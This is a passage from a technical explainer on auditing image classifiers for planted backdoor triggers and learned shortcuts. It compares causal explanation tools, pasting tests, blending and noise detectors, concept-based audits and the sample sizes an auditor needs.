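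|E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)]|

Here do(x = x′) denotes the intervention. The offset b ensures that a neuron with a value of 0 also changes. For example, if a and b are both 1, its value becomes 1.

To check this, the researchers used pictures with triggers to identify neurons that stood out only on such pictures. Using interventions and only clean pictures, they found 90.3% of these neurons, averaged over 14 backdoored networks, but also 26.7% of the neurons that stood out only on clean pictures. SODA then looks for a class whose pattern of influential neurons differs from those of the other classes. It identified all 14 backdoored networks and flagged none of the seven clean ones.

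The experiment shows that clean images can be enough to detect a backdoor when the auditor can intervene on neurons, though twenty-one networks are too few to establish a low error rate. An auditor who can only switch a clean image's pixels on or off cannot activate a neuron that responds to a trigger missing from that image.

### One picture can have several sufficient sets

A trigger or watermark that is in the picture can still be missing from the explanation. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extended ReX with a tool called MULTEX that looks for several sufficient sets in the same picture:

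1. Rank the pixels by approximate responsibility, as ReX does.
2. Place a circle, called a searchlight, at a random position and show the classifier only the pixels inside it.
3. If the label doesn't return, enlarge the circle and try again. After a fixed number of enlargements, go back to the original size and move to a neighbouring position, favouring areas with higher average responsibility.
4. When the label returns, shrink the set by revealing only the pixels inside the circle, in ranked order, until the classifier gives the label again.
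5. Repeat this with other searchlights, then keep as many sets as possible that overlap by no more than a chosen amount.

The researchers ran MULTEX on ResNet50, allowing no overlap and at most ten sets per picture. These shares are calculated from their counts:

| Separate sets found | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC 2012 | ECSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 20.1% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 29.2% | 24.8% |
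| 3 | 26.7% | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| 4 | 24.8% | 15.3% | 17.1% |
| 5 or more | 22.4% | 7.0% | 12.8% |

More than nine in ten ImageNet pictures had at least two separate sufficient sets. Many of these sets produced the label with much less confidence than the whole picture. When each set had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the share of pictures with two or more fell to 48% for ImageNet, 36% for PASCAL and 45% for ECSSD.

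The number of explanations also depends on the classifier and the kind of image. MULTEX found fewer for a vision transformer than for ResNet50. Kelly and colleagues report that no image in their medical datasets had multiple explanations.

These counts cover only sets that don't overlap. If sets may overlap, a picture of n pixels can have as many as C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) minimal sufficient sets, the number of ways to choose half of its pixels. The MULTEX paper proves that this limit can be reached with the example of an all-green picture and a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient set. A picture with 16 pixels has 12,870 such sets, and one of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 10^306, so no tool can list them all in general.

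#### How one set can hide a shortcut

ResNet50 labelled one ImageNet photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MULTEX found three sufficient sets for that label. Two included part of the racket and produced the label with a confidence of about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A tool that returned only one of the first two sets would not have shown that part of the shorts was also enough.

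This suggests that the network associates tennis clothes with rackets, but the evidence is a single photograph, and the confidence was low for all three sets. To find out how much the association matters, we would need to know how often the network predicts a racket when the image shows a player without one.

ReX's preference for small sets can hide a watermark in the same way. Suppose a watermark needs 400 visible pixels to produce the label "horse", and the horse's muzzle needs only 250. Each watermark pixel then has an exact responsibility of 1/400 and each muzzle pixel 1/250, so the muzzle ranks first. ReX would probably return the muzzle, which is a correct sufficient set. The auditor would see nothing wrong, even though the watermark alone could also produce the label, as under the either-or rule.

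A single query can show that another minimal sufficient set exists. The auditor hides the whole set that ReX returned and leaves the rest visible. If the label stays the same, the remaining pixels are sufficient, so they contain a minimal sufficient set that shares no pixels with the first. This is true even if the classifier isn't monotonic. The auditor can then run ReX on the remaining pixels and repeat the process until the label changes.

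Even if hiding a sufficient set changes the label, the image may contain another, separate sufficient set. Under the grass rule, for example, the horse's head and body are sufficient and hiding them changes the label, but the patch alone is also sufficient.

MULTEX can find some of the sets that this process misses, because its searchlights start at random positions. A searchlight that lands on a watermark reveals it even if the ranking puts the watermark last. If each searchlight had a one in ten chance of landing on the watermark, ten of them would find it about 65% of the time. MULTEX takes about 15 seconds per picture, which is fast enough for an auditor to use it on suspicious pictures.

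*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem inside neural networks. When several mechanisms are each enough to produce a behaviour, switching one off may change nothing because the others compensate. The paper calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. Hiding one set and searching the rest is one such intervention.

#### What deletion curves measure

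Several sufficient sets can also make a good ranking look bad. A deletion curve shows how the model's confidence falls as pixels are hidden in ranked order. People usually treat a small area under the curve as a sign of a good ranking, because hiding the important pixels should lower confidence quickly. But Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion curve reflects the quality of the model for particular types of images, rather than the quality of the explanation.

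As a simplified example, suppose the classifier's confidence is 1 if at least one complete cue is visible and 0 otherwise. Each cue covers 15% of the image, and the ranking lists all the pixels of one cue before those of the next.

| Cues in the picture | Area under insertion curve | Area under deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | about 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | about 0.45 |

The ranking finds a sufficient set equally quickly in the image with one cue and the image with four, but its deletion curve is much worse with four. Hiding a single pixel of the cue drops the confidence to 0 when there is only one, whereas with four the confidence stays at 1 until three whole cues are hidden.

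In this example, a ranking that began with one pixel from each cue would break all four cues almost immediately, and its deletion area would be close to 0. A high deletion curve therefore shows that a ranking takes many deletions to remove a necessary set, which isn't necessarily a fault if the ranking was designed to find sufficient sets.

When the insertion and deletion curves are both high, an auditor has reason to look for other sufficient sets. The curves suggest that the ranking found one such set and that the classifier could do without it.

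### A small set can be normal

Whether a sufficient set is unusually small depends on the model. Kelly and colleagues compared their 15 models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using the same ReX settings and random seed for all of them. They knew the correct labels for 500 of the pictures. The ranges below cover the three models of each design:

| Design | All labelled pictures | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
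|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% | 88–89% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% | 89% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% | 87–90% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% | 83–84% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% | 80–84% |

After allowing for differences between the models, the researchers estimate that sets for wrong answers were 2.6 percentage points larger than those for right answers. They call this a small effect but suggest that it could support an extra check after classification, which would compare the size of a new set with the sizes of the model's earlier sets for right and wrong answers. A compact trigger would probably pass this check, because it would produce a small set like those for right answers.

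Set sizes also vary greatly from image to image. In the comparison of ReX with other tools, the standard deviation of set size for ResNet50 was larger than the mean, so even a set covering 0.8% of the image would be less than one standard deviation below the mean.

#### Earlier worries about small sets

Researchers worried about small sufficient sets before ReX existed. Besides its CIFAR-10 results, the 2020 paper *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, by Brandon Carter and three co-authors, reported that pixels from the borders of ImageNet pictures were enough to train and test a classifier. The pixels came unaltered from real pictures, so the models weren't responding to an adversarial change.

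Combining the answers of several networks was a partial remedy, and so was randomly dropping part of the input during training.

Five years later, Kelly and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data tended to use less of the picture. EVA Giant, which has a billion parameters, needed only 5.4% of it on average. They call such models "myopic" and suggest that using so little of the picture may be a sign of overfitting, which means learning details of the training data that don't apply more generally.

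They also suggest a more favourable interpretation, that small sets may be a sign of robustness. A model that copes well with masked pictures will recognise an object after ReX has revealed only a little of it. We can't tell from a set's size alone which interpretation is right for a particular model.

#### What to compare the size with

To use a size test, an auditor needs to know how small the sets normally are for clean classifiers. The best comparison would be with several clean classifiers that have the same design, input size and training data as the suspect one. ReX should use the same masking value and settings for all of them, since both affect the size of the sets. The pictures should also have the same predicted label, because some classes have smaller distinctive features than others. The auditor can then estimate how often a clean classifier produces a set as small as the suspicious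 one.

If an auditor has no clean classifiers of this kind, the next best option is to compare the suspicious picture with trusted pictures that the suspect classifier gives the same label. If the classifier normally needs 8% of a picture to label it "speed limit" but needs only 0.5% of the suspicious one, that picture deserves a closer look. This comparison would miss a shortcut that is common in the trusted pictures, because small sets of pixels would then look normal.

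In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and argues that researchers should check interpretability methods in a similar way, for example by applying them to a network with random weights.

ReX would return a sufficient set even for a network with random weights, because it reveals pixels until the network gives the original label again, which happens at the latest when the whole image is visible. The existence of a set therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything. But such a network is a poor baseline for a size test, because the auditor wants to know whether a set is unusually small for a trained classifier without a backdoor.

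#### A person still has to judge the region

Even a good baseline would only identify unusual pixel sets. Kelly and colleagues show results from five models for one photograph of a seashell. Four relied on the upper part of the shell, while ResNet152 used very few pixels from a completely different part of the picture. A simple alarm for small sets in odd places might flag ResNet152, although nobody is known to have tampered with it.

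A set of pixels can also lie on the animal and still produce the wrong label. The best model of each design labelled a grey fox "hyena", using pixels from the middle and rear of its body. None of the sets included the tail, whose black stripe and tip would help a person recognise the fox.

In another photograph, a ConvNext model and an EVA model used very similar sets of pixels, but ConvNext answered "television" and EVA answered "home theater", the correct label. The sets show which pixels were enough for each answer, but not why the answers differed.

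Someone who knows what the labels mean therefore has to judge the region. This can be hard with a medical scan, where only a specialist can tell a sign of disease from a mark left by the equipment.

### Triggers that aren't patches

A tested set of pixels is most useful when the trigger occupies a small part of the picture. Many backdoors use other kinds of trigger:

- **Blended triggers** mix a faint pattern into the whole picture.
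- **Sinusoidal triggers** add faint waves of light and dark.
- **Warped triggers** bend the picture slightly.
- **Semantic triggers** are ordinary properties of the scene, such as the colour of a car.

Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, measured how local the effects of these triggers are inside a network. He compared the features that a ResNet-18 computed for CIFAR-10 pictures with and without each trigger. The first column of results shows how concentrated the change was in one part of the picture at an early layer, where values near 1 mean very concentrated and values near 0 mean spread out:

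| Trigger | Concentration of the change | Success rate after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 0.939 | 13.9% |
| Warp | 0.007 | 68.3% |
| Blended | 0.000 | 88.8% |
| Sinusoidal | 0.00002 | 94.1% |

The repair was meant to remove the main direction in which the trigger changed the network's features. It largely worked for the patch and failed for the other triggers. Yu points out that locality explains why the patch is different, but not why the warp was easier to remove than the remaining two.

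These figures come from one network design and very small images, and they describe features inside the network rather than sets of pixels. Still, they suggest that results for patches may not apply to other types of triggers.

#### What masking does to a faint pattern

Every pixel in a picture with a blended trigger contains some of the original scene and some of the trigger, so an auditor who reveals a pixel reveals both. The backdoor might then behave like the classifier that counts green pixels. If it works whenever at least half of the pattern is visible, wherever that half is, then any half of the picture is a minimal sufficient set, and all the pixels have the same responsibility.

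If ReX cut this picture into four equal rectangles, each would have a responsibility of 1/2 and the search would stop, as with the trigger made of four corner marks. ReX would eventually show the auditor roughly half of the picture, containing half of the dog, as the explanation for the label "cat".

That set would be correct, and its size might be a useful warning, since the average sizes for the 15 ordinary models were no higher than 25%. But it wouldn't show the auditor what the trigger looked like. If a small fragment of the pattern were enough, ReX might find a smaller set, but the fragment would look like an ordinary part of the dog.

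Warped triggers are similar because they bend the image, which moves its contents slightly without adding anything, so no set of visible pixels would look out of place.

#### When the trigger is a property of the scene

One of Sun and colleagues' semantic backdoors makes a network label green cars "frog" without anyone adding anything to the picture. The network misclassified all the green cars in the test, and its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was 85%, compared with 88% for a clean network of the same design.

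Defences such as Neural Cleanse look for an unusually small patch that changes the label, but the researchers point out that semantic triggers "are not bounded by size". The existing defences they tested were not effective against these backdoors.

A sufficient set for a green car might be part of its door. The auditor would see a piece of car labelled "frog", which is clearly wrong but could be an ordinary mistake. ReX's causal model has no variable for the car's colour, so it can't represent "the car is green" as a cause of the label, even though that is the best description of the backdoor.

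Masking might work better for some other semantic triggers. Another of the networks labels a handwritten 8 as a 3 if the background is blue. The digit and the background occupy different pixels, so a sufficient set could show that the label depends on some of the background. In a third network, the trigger is good lighting on a photograph of a hand sign, which affects the whole picture and so has no separate region.

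Recolouring is a better test than masking for the green car and for the colour cast on the clothing pictures. Chockler and Halpern's original model allows recolouring because its pixel variables hold colours. But the auditor has to think of the colour first, whereas ReX can search for a patch without being told what to look for.

#### Other patterns can activate the same backdoor

Even if ReX finds a trigger and the model's owner retrains the classifier to ignore it, other patterns may still activate the backdoor. Abad and colleagues applied two published repair methods to backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The first reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, and the second to between 7% and 10%, where guessing would give about 10%. The researchers then searched for other patterns that moved the network's features in the same direction as the original trigger. These patterns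 produced the target label for 74% to 87% of images after the first repair, and for 63% to 85% after the second.

The paper concludes that a backdoor is a region of the network's feature space that many different patterns can reach. This is plausible, but each pattern was fitted to one picture, much like an adversarial example, and adversarial examples also work on clean models. The main comparison with clean models used only the original trigger, so it doesn't show how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor. A single new pattern that worked on most pictures would be stronger evidence, but the paper leaves the search for one to future work.

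A defender who only wants to detect a backdoor doesn't need to recover the original trigger, because any pattern that activates the backdoor will do. A sufficient set that contains only a fragment of the trigger can therefore reveal the backdoor. But if the classifier stops responding to that fragment after a repair, the defender can't conclude that the backdoor is gone.

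## Testing a suspected patch on many images

Suppose ReX finds that a sticker is enough for a classifier to label one photograph of a stop sign "speed limit". To learn whether the classifier depends on the sticker in general, the auditor has to put the sticker on other photographs and count how often the classifier labels them "speed limit".

### The pasting test

1. Extract a sufficient set from the suspicious picture with ReX, and note the label t that it produces.
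2. Pick m new pictures at random from other classes, leaving out any that the classifier already labels t.
3. Paste the set onto each of them in its original position and query the classifier.
4. Compute the flip rate, the share of the m pictures that now get the label t.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with sufficient sets of about the same size from ordinary pictures, counting how often each brings its own label with it.
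6. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the m pictures, to see how often merely covering that area changes the label.

Step 5 matters because a legitimate feature can also transfer its label to other images, as the junco patch did on 78% of hummingbird pictures. Ordinary sets usually do this much less often. Even the high-confidence sets that Chanchal and colleagues pasted onto other photographs kept their label only about 20% of the time, so a sticker with a flip rate of 95% would stand out clearly.

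ReX may return only a fragment of the sticker, and a fragment that works on a plain background can fail on a busy photograph. The auditor should also paste the whole visible sticker and try it in other positions, in case the backdoor responds to it there.

A patch with a low flip rate may still be a shortcut or trigger. It may work only when something else is in the picture, as under the both-needed rule, or stop working near grass, as under the grass rule. An auditor with enough pictures of each class and type of scene can find such patterns by recording the flip rate separately for each.

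### Other photographs as the filling

The pasting test is a form of multi-context sufficiency. A masking function can fill the hidden pixels with another photograph, and the fully masked picture is then simply that photograph. Let uᵢ be the context in which photograph i fills every pixel. Revealing the set S in uᵢ produces the same picture as pasting S onto photograph i, so the label follows S on all m photographs exactly when

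(M, uᵢ) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1) for every i from 1 to m.

This is the condition EXMC1, with K = {u₁, …, u_m}. To be a multi-context sufficient set, S must also be minimal, and pasting it as a whole doesn't test that. If the label follows on 47 of 50 photographs, S fails EXMC1, but the 94% flip rate still estimates β, the share of contexts in which setting these pixels brings about the label.

The whole sequence appears to be untested on backdoored classifiers, like ReX itself, but some of its parts have been published:

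| Part of the test | Standing |
|---|---|
| Extracting sufficient sets with ReX | Published, for ordinary classifiers |
| Pasting such sets onto other photographs | Published, for ordinary classifiers |
| Pasting a suspicious region onto clean pictures to detect an attack | Published, with regions from a white-box tool |
| Comparing with ReX's sets of the same size from ordinary pictures | Inferred |
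| Reading the flip rate as a measure of multi-context sufficiency | Inferred from the definitions |

Step 5 takes most of the queries. Twenty ReX searches at about 2,100 queries each take 42,000 queries, whereas pasting twenty sets onto 50 pictures takes 1,000. The auditor can reuse the ordinary sets for later suspects of similar size.

### An earlier pasting test

*SentiNet* (2018) describes a detector built on the same idea. It targets attacks that change only one connected part of a picture and work on many different pictures, which the paper calls localized universal attacks. The detector uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the label and overlays that region on 100 clean pictures. If the classifier then gives most of them the same label as the original picture, the original is suspicious.

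A large region can also change labels by covering the objects beneath it. To separate this effect from that of the region's contents, the detector repeats the overlay with noise in place of the contents. It then compares the results with those for benign pictures, which show how ordinary regions behave. Steps 5 and 6 above serve the same purposes.

*SentiNet* relies on Grad-CAM, which needs access to the model's internals, so an auditor with only black-box access can't run it. Replacing Grad-CAM with ReX would remove that obstacle, and the extracted region would already be known to be sufficient for the classification on a masked background. However, ReX may return only a fragment of a trigger when a heat map would cover all of it.

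A region that passes this test could be a planted trigger or an adversarial patch, which someone can compute to work against a clean model on many images. The image is an attack in both cases, but only a backdoor gives the model's owner a reason to suspect the training.

### Blending the whole picture

An auditor can also look for a trigger without locating it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) blends each incoming picture with 100 others from a held-out collection. An ordinary classifier cannot reliably label a blend of a handwritten 8 and a 3. But if the 8 contains a trigger that overrides everything else, a backdoored classifier gives the attacker's label to nearly every blend.

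They measured this with entropy, which is 0 when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and higher when it spreads the probability out. With yₙᵢ as the probability of class i for blend n, and N blends, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

A low score marks the picture as suspicious. The formula averages the classifier's uncertainty about each blend, and doesn't measure whether the labels differ between blends. A clean picture would also score 0 if the classifier confidently gave each of its 100 blends a different label. In practice, the score works because blends of two pictures seem to leave classifiers unsure. Someone who sees only the labels could count how often the most common one occurs, but this isn't the paper's test.

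To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues computed H for clean pictures, fitted a normal distribution and chose the value below which 1% of clean pictures should fall. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each of five cases. In four of them, this threshold missed no triggered pictures. In the fifth, a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%, although they claim in the text that it missed less than 1% in every case.

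Because the method analyzes the whole picture, it can also detect some triggers that aren't small patches. When the trigger was a Hello Kitty image laid over the entire picture at 70% transparency, the method separated every clean picture from every triggered one, but the margin was narrow. The lowest clean score was 0.0035, and the highest triggered score was 0.0024.

The method is weak against triggers that work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model in which the trigger changed 98.2% of pictures from seven source classes to "horse", but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a picture from a source class with something else can remove the features that the trigger depends on. The scores of clean and triggered pictures still had different distributions, but a defender would need examples with the trigger to find a threshold, and normally has none.

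### Adding noise, with labels only

Blending works less well against later attacks. In *BBCaL*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested it against nine attacks and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, blending scored 0.98 for an ordinary patch but 0.46 for a warped trigger and 0.49 for ISSBA, an attack that fits a different trigger to each picture.

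Their own detector needs only the classifier's output labels. It adds random noise to a picture at seven increasing levels and records where the label first changes. The labels of clean pictures tend to change in the middle of the range. A patch that works on any picture keeps working under heavy noise, so the picture's label changes late or never. A trigger fitted to one picture stops working when that picture changes even a little, so the label changes at once. The detector therefore flags pictures whose labels change very early, very late or never.

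The published formula for this position compares the label of each noisy picture with that of the least noisy one. Read literally, it can't detect a change at the first noise level, where a fitted trigger should fail. A reimplementation should probably compare with the label of the original picture instead.

These are the average AUROC values over the nine attacks, with the values for the ordinary patch beside them:

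| Collection | Blending, average | Noise, average | Blending, patch | Noise, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Traffic signs | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Noise's advantage over masking comes almost entirely from the less ordinary triggers. When Hu and colleagues replaced noise with random masking on CIFAR-10, masking did nearly as well on the patch, at 0.89, but fell to 0.47 on the warped trigger. This fits the earlier concern that masking may reveal little when a trigger warps the whole image.

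The noise test is better suited to initial screening than to a final decision. For the patch on CIFAR-10, it flagged every triggered picture, and 85% of the pictures it flagged had the trigger. If the test set contained equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, as the other detectors' results suggest, the noise test also flagged about 18% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would produce about 1,760 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 pictures with ten triggers. An auditor could then run ReX and the pasting test on only the flagged pictures, which would take much less computation than running them on all 10,000.

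Hu and colleagues draw causal graphs in which the attack creates a false path between picture and label, and they describe the noise as a counterfactual intervention. This differs from Halpern's use of causality. Their detector doesn't identify the pixels that caused a label or check any set for minimality.

### Reconstructing a trigger without a triggered picture

The detectors above all need a picture that contains the trigger, but Neural Cleanse, the white-box method of Wang and colleagues, needs only clean pictures. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that achieves a high flip rate, and it flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. This is in effect the reverse of the pasting test, which starts with a suspected patch and measures its flip rate.

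Neural Cleanse was an early defence, but it relies on assumptions that later attacks break. Gao and colleagues cite reports that large triggers evade both it and *SentiNet*. They also interpret its published results on a face dataset as showing that it fails when more than 36.9% of the classes have their own triggers. This makes sense because Neural Cleanse looks for classes that stand out, and infected classes no longer stand out once there are many of them. Gao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but other work also suggests that Neural Cleanse has limits. The semantic backdoors of Sun and colleagues have no small patch to find, and the natural triggers that Liu and colleagues studied can make a clean model look infected.

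### Counting label changes across a dataset

A shortcut is easier to study in bulk than a trigger, because it occurs in the auditor's own pictures. The counterfactual frequency tables of Hinns and Martens show which kinds of object most often change the label when somebody edits them. A segmentation model divides each picture into named parts, such as "tree" or "watermark". An editing program blurs, recolours or paints over one part at a time, and the classifier labels the result. For each name l, the table counts

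CoF(l) = Σₓ Σⱼ 1[part j of picture x has the name l, and editing it changes the label],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The classifier only has to return labels.

To test this on a known shortcut, they trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures, or about 5% of the whole collection. An inpainting program then removed the watermarks, while the other parts were blurred. The count looks quite different depending on what it is divided by:

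| Part | Label changes, share of all pictures | Label changes, share of the part's occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | under 15% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |

Trees and grass top the first column because they appear in so many pictures. The second column corrects for this and ranks the watermark first, but its lead over "banner" is too small to mean much, given that the table includes parts with as few as 20 occurrences. An auditor who saw only this table would have several candidates to investigate. Training a second model on the same horse pictures without watermarks would show how much of the 24.5% comes from the shortcut.

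The method edits one part of an image at a time, so it can miss a watermark when the horse alone is enough for the classifier to label the image "horse". Pasting the watermark onto zebra pictures would avoid this problem because they contain no horse.

Another of their classifiers sorted photographs of people by activity. It reached 99.43% accuracy on its training pictures but 21.41% on test pictures with different surroundings. In the training pictures, climbers were always on rock walls, and blurring rock caused 46.2% of the label changes for "climbing". The auditor could see this without the test pictures, which is the method's main attraction. However, the 46.2% is a share of label changes, so it also reflects how often rock appears.

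The segmentation model limits what the table can contain. A common set of 133 labels has no "watermark", so Hinns and Martens used a model that accepts written prompts and asked it to find watermarks. They could do this only because someone already suspected watermarks.

### Letting a model name the concepts

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automate the choice of names. A multimodal language model lists what it sees in each picture, a second model outlines each item, and a third removes it and fills the gap. The score for a concept k in picture x is the drop in confidence for the original label ŷ:

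s = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x without k).

The system stores these scores for a whole dataset in a knowledge graph, so an auditor can ask which concepts matter most for a class. It has black-box access to the classifier but needs the classifier's confidence scores, not just its labels.

On 15,380 pictures, removing the most influential concept lowered ResNet50's confidence by 93.9% on average, compared with 84.1% for CE-FAM, a method with access to the network's internals. This shows that the concepts contain evidence the classifier uses, but not that any of them is a shortcut. The most influential concept will often be the object itself, and the test accepted regions covering almost the whole picture. A person still has to judge whether a concept is a shortcut, such as "watermark" for the class "horse".

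The naming step is probably the weak point for detecting triggers. A language model may well list a yellow sticker on a stop sign, but it could easily overlook sixteen odd pixels in a corner. Russo and colleagues report no test on backdoored classifiers. ReX doesn't depend on names, so it could find an unexpected region in one picture, and the concept scores could then be used to check whether something similar matters across the dataset.

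#### Searching without any pictures

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use no pictures of their own. Their system writes a short description, has an image generator turn it into a picture, and records the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. Two language-model agents then revise the description to raise that confidence. After many rounds, the words that raised the confidence most describe what the classifier associates with the class.

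In one test, the classifier had to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds and had learned to rely on the background. The system found the word "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used such words to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier with more weight on the groups it did badly on. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.6%. On photographs of celebrities, it rose from 47.7% to 90.0%. The words were evidently close to the real shortcuts.

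The search needed a hint, since it started from "a picture of a bird". It is also slow. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so the maximum of 1,000 rounds would take over four hours for one class.

Carnemolla and colleagues found that the search works poorly when the classifier relies on textures or fine colour patterns that are hard to put into words. Their example is the howler monkey, whose photographs often have dense foliage in the background. This seriously limits the search's use for finding triggers, because an image generator might draw "a small white square in the corner" but could hardly reproduce an arbitrary pattern of sixteen coloured pixels. There is also little to steer the search towards a trigger, since ordinary pictures of a speed-limit sign already produce the high confidence it is designed to find.

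### How many pictures are enough?

If a share p of pictures carries a feature, the chance that a random sample of n pictures contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share with the feature | Chance that 100 pictures include one | Pictures needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

ReX can miss a feature that is in the sample. Suppose it returns the watermark in only half of the pictures that contain it, because the horse is often enough for the classification. If 1% of pictures contain the watermark, ReX finds it in only 0.5% of all pictures, and the auditor needs 598 pictures instead of 299.

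If pasting a patch onto 50 images changes none of their labels, the auditor can put a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the patch's flip rate. A patch with a true flip rate of q would leave all 50 labels unchanged with probability (1 − q)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 pastes with no label changes. If 45 of the 50 labels change instead, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 78% to 97%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

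A suspected patch that is no different from 19 ordinary sets still has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest flip rate of the twenty. An auditor who runs this comparison on 100 such patches should therefore expect about five to rank first by luck. Retesting the patches that rank first, using new pictures, would expose most of these false positives.

All these figures hold only if the auditor draws pictures independently and at random from the population the conclusion is about. Three hundred frames from one drive through a town aren't independent, because the same few signs appear repeatedly. The bound of 6% applies only to one patch, in one position, on the kind of picture the auditor sampled. Testing 50 pictures of city streets gives no such bound for country roads, and a patch of another colour needs its own test.

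An attacker can make the sampling formula useless by keeping the trigger out of the auditor's pictures. The share p is then 0, so the auditor will not find the trigger however many pictures they examine. The trigger's rarity in that collection also doesn't predict how often it will appear in use, because the attacker decides when to show it. Pictures from the system's operation, especially those that received surprising labels, are therefore more useful to the auditor than a larger sample from the same clean source.
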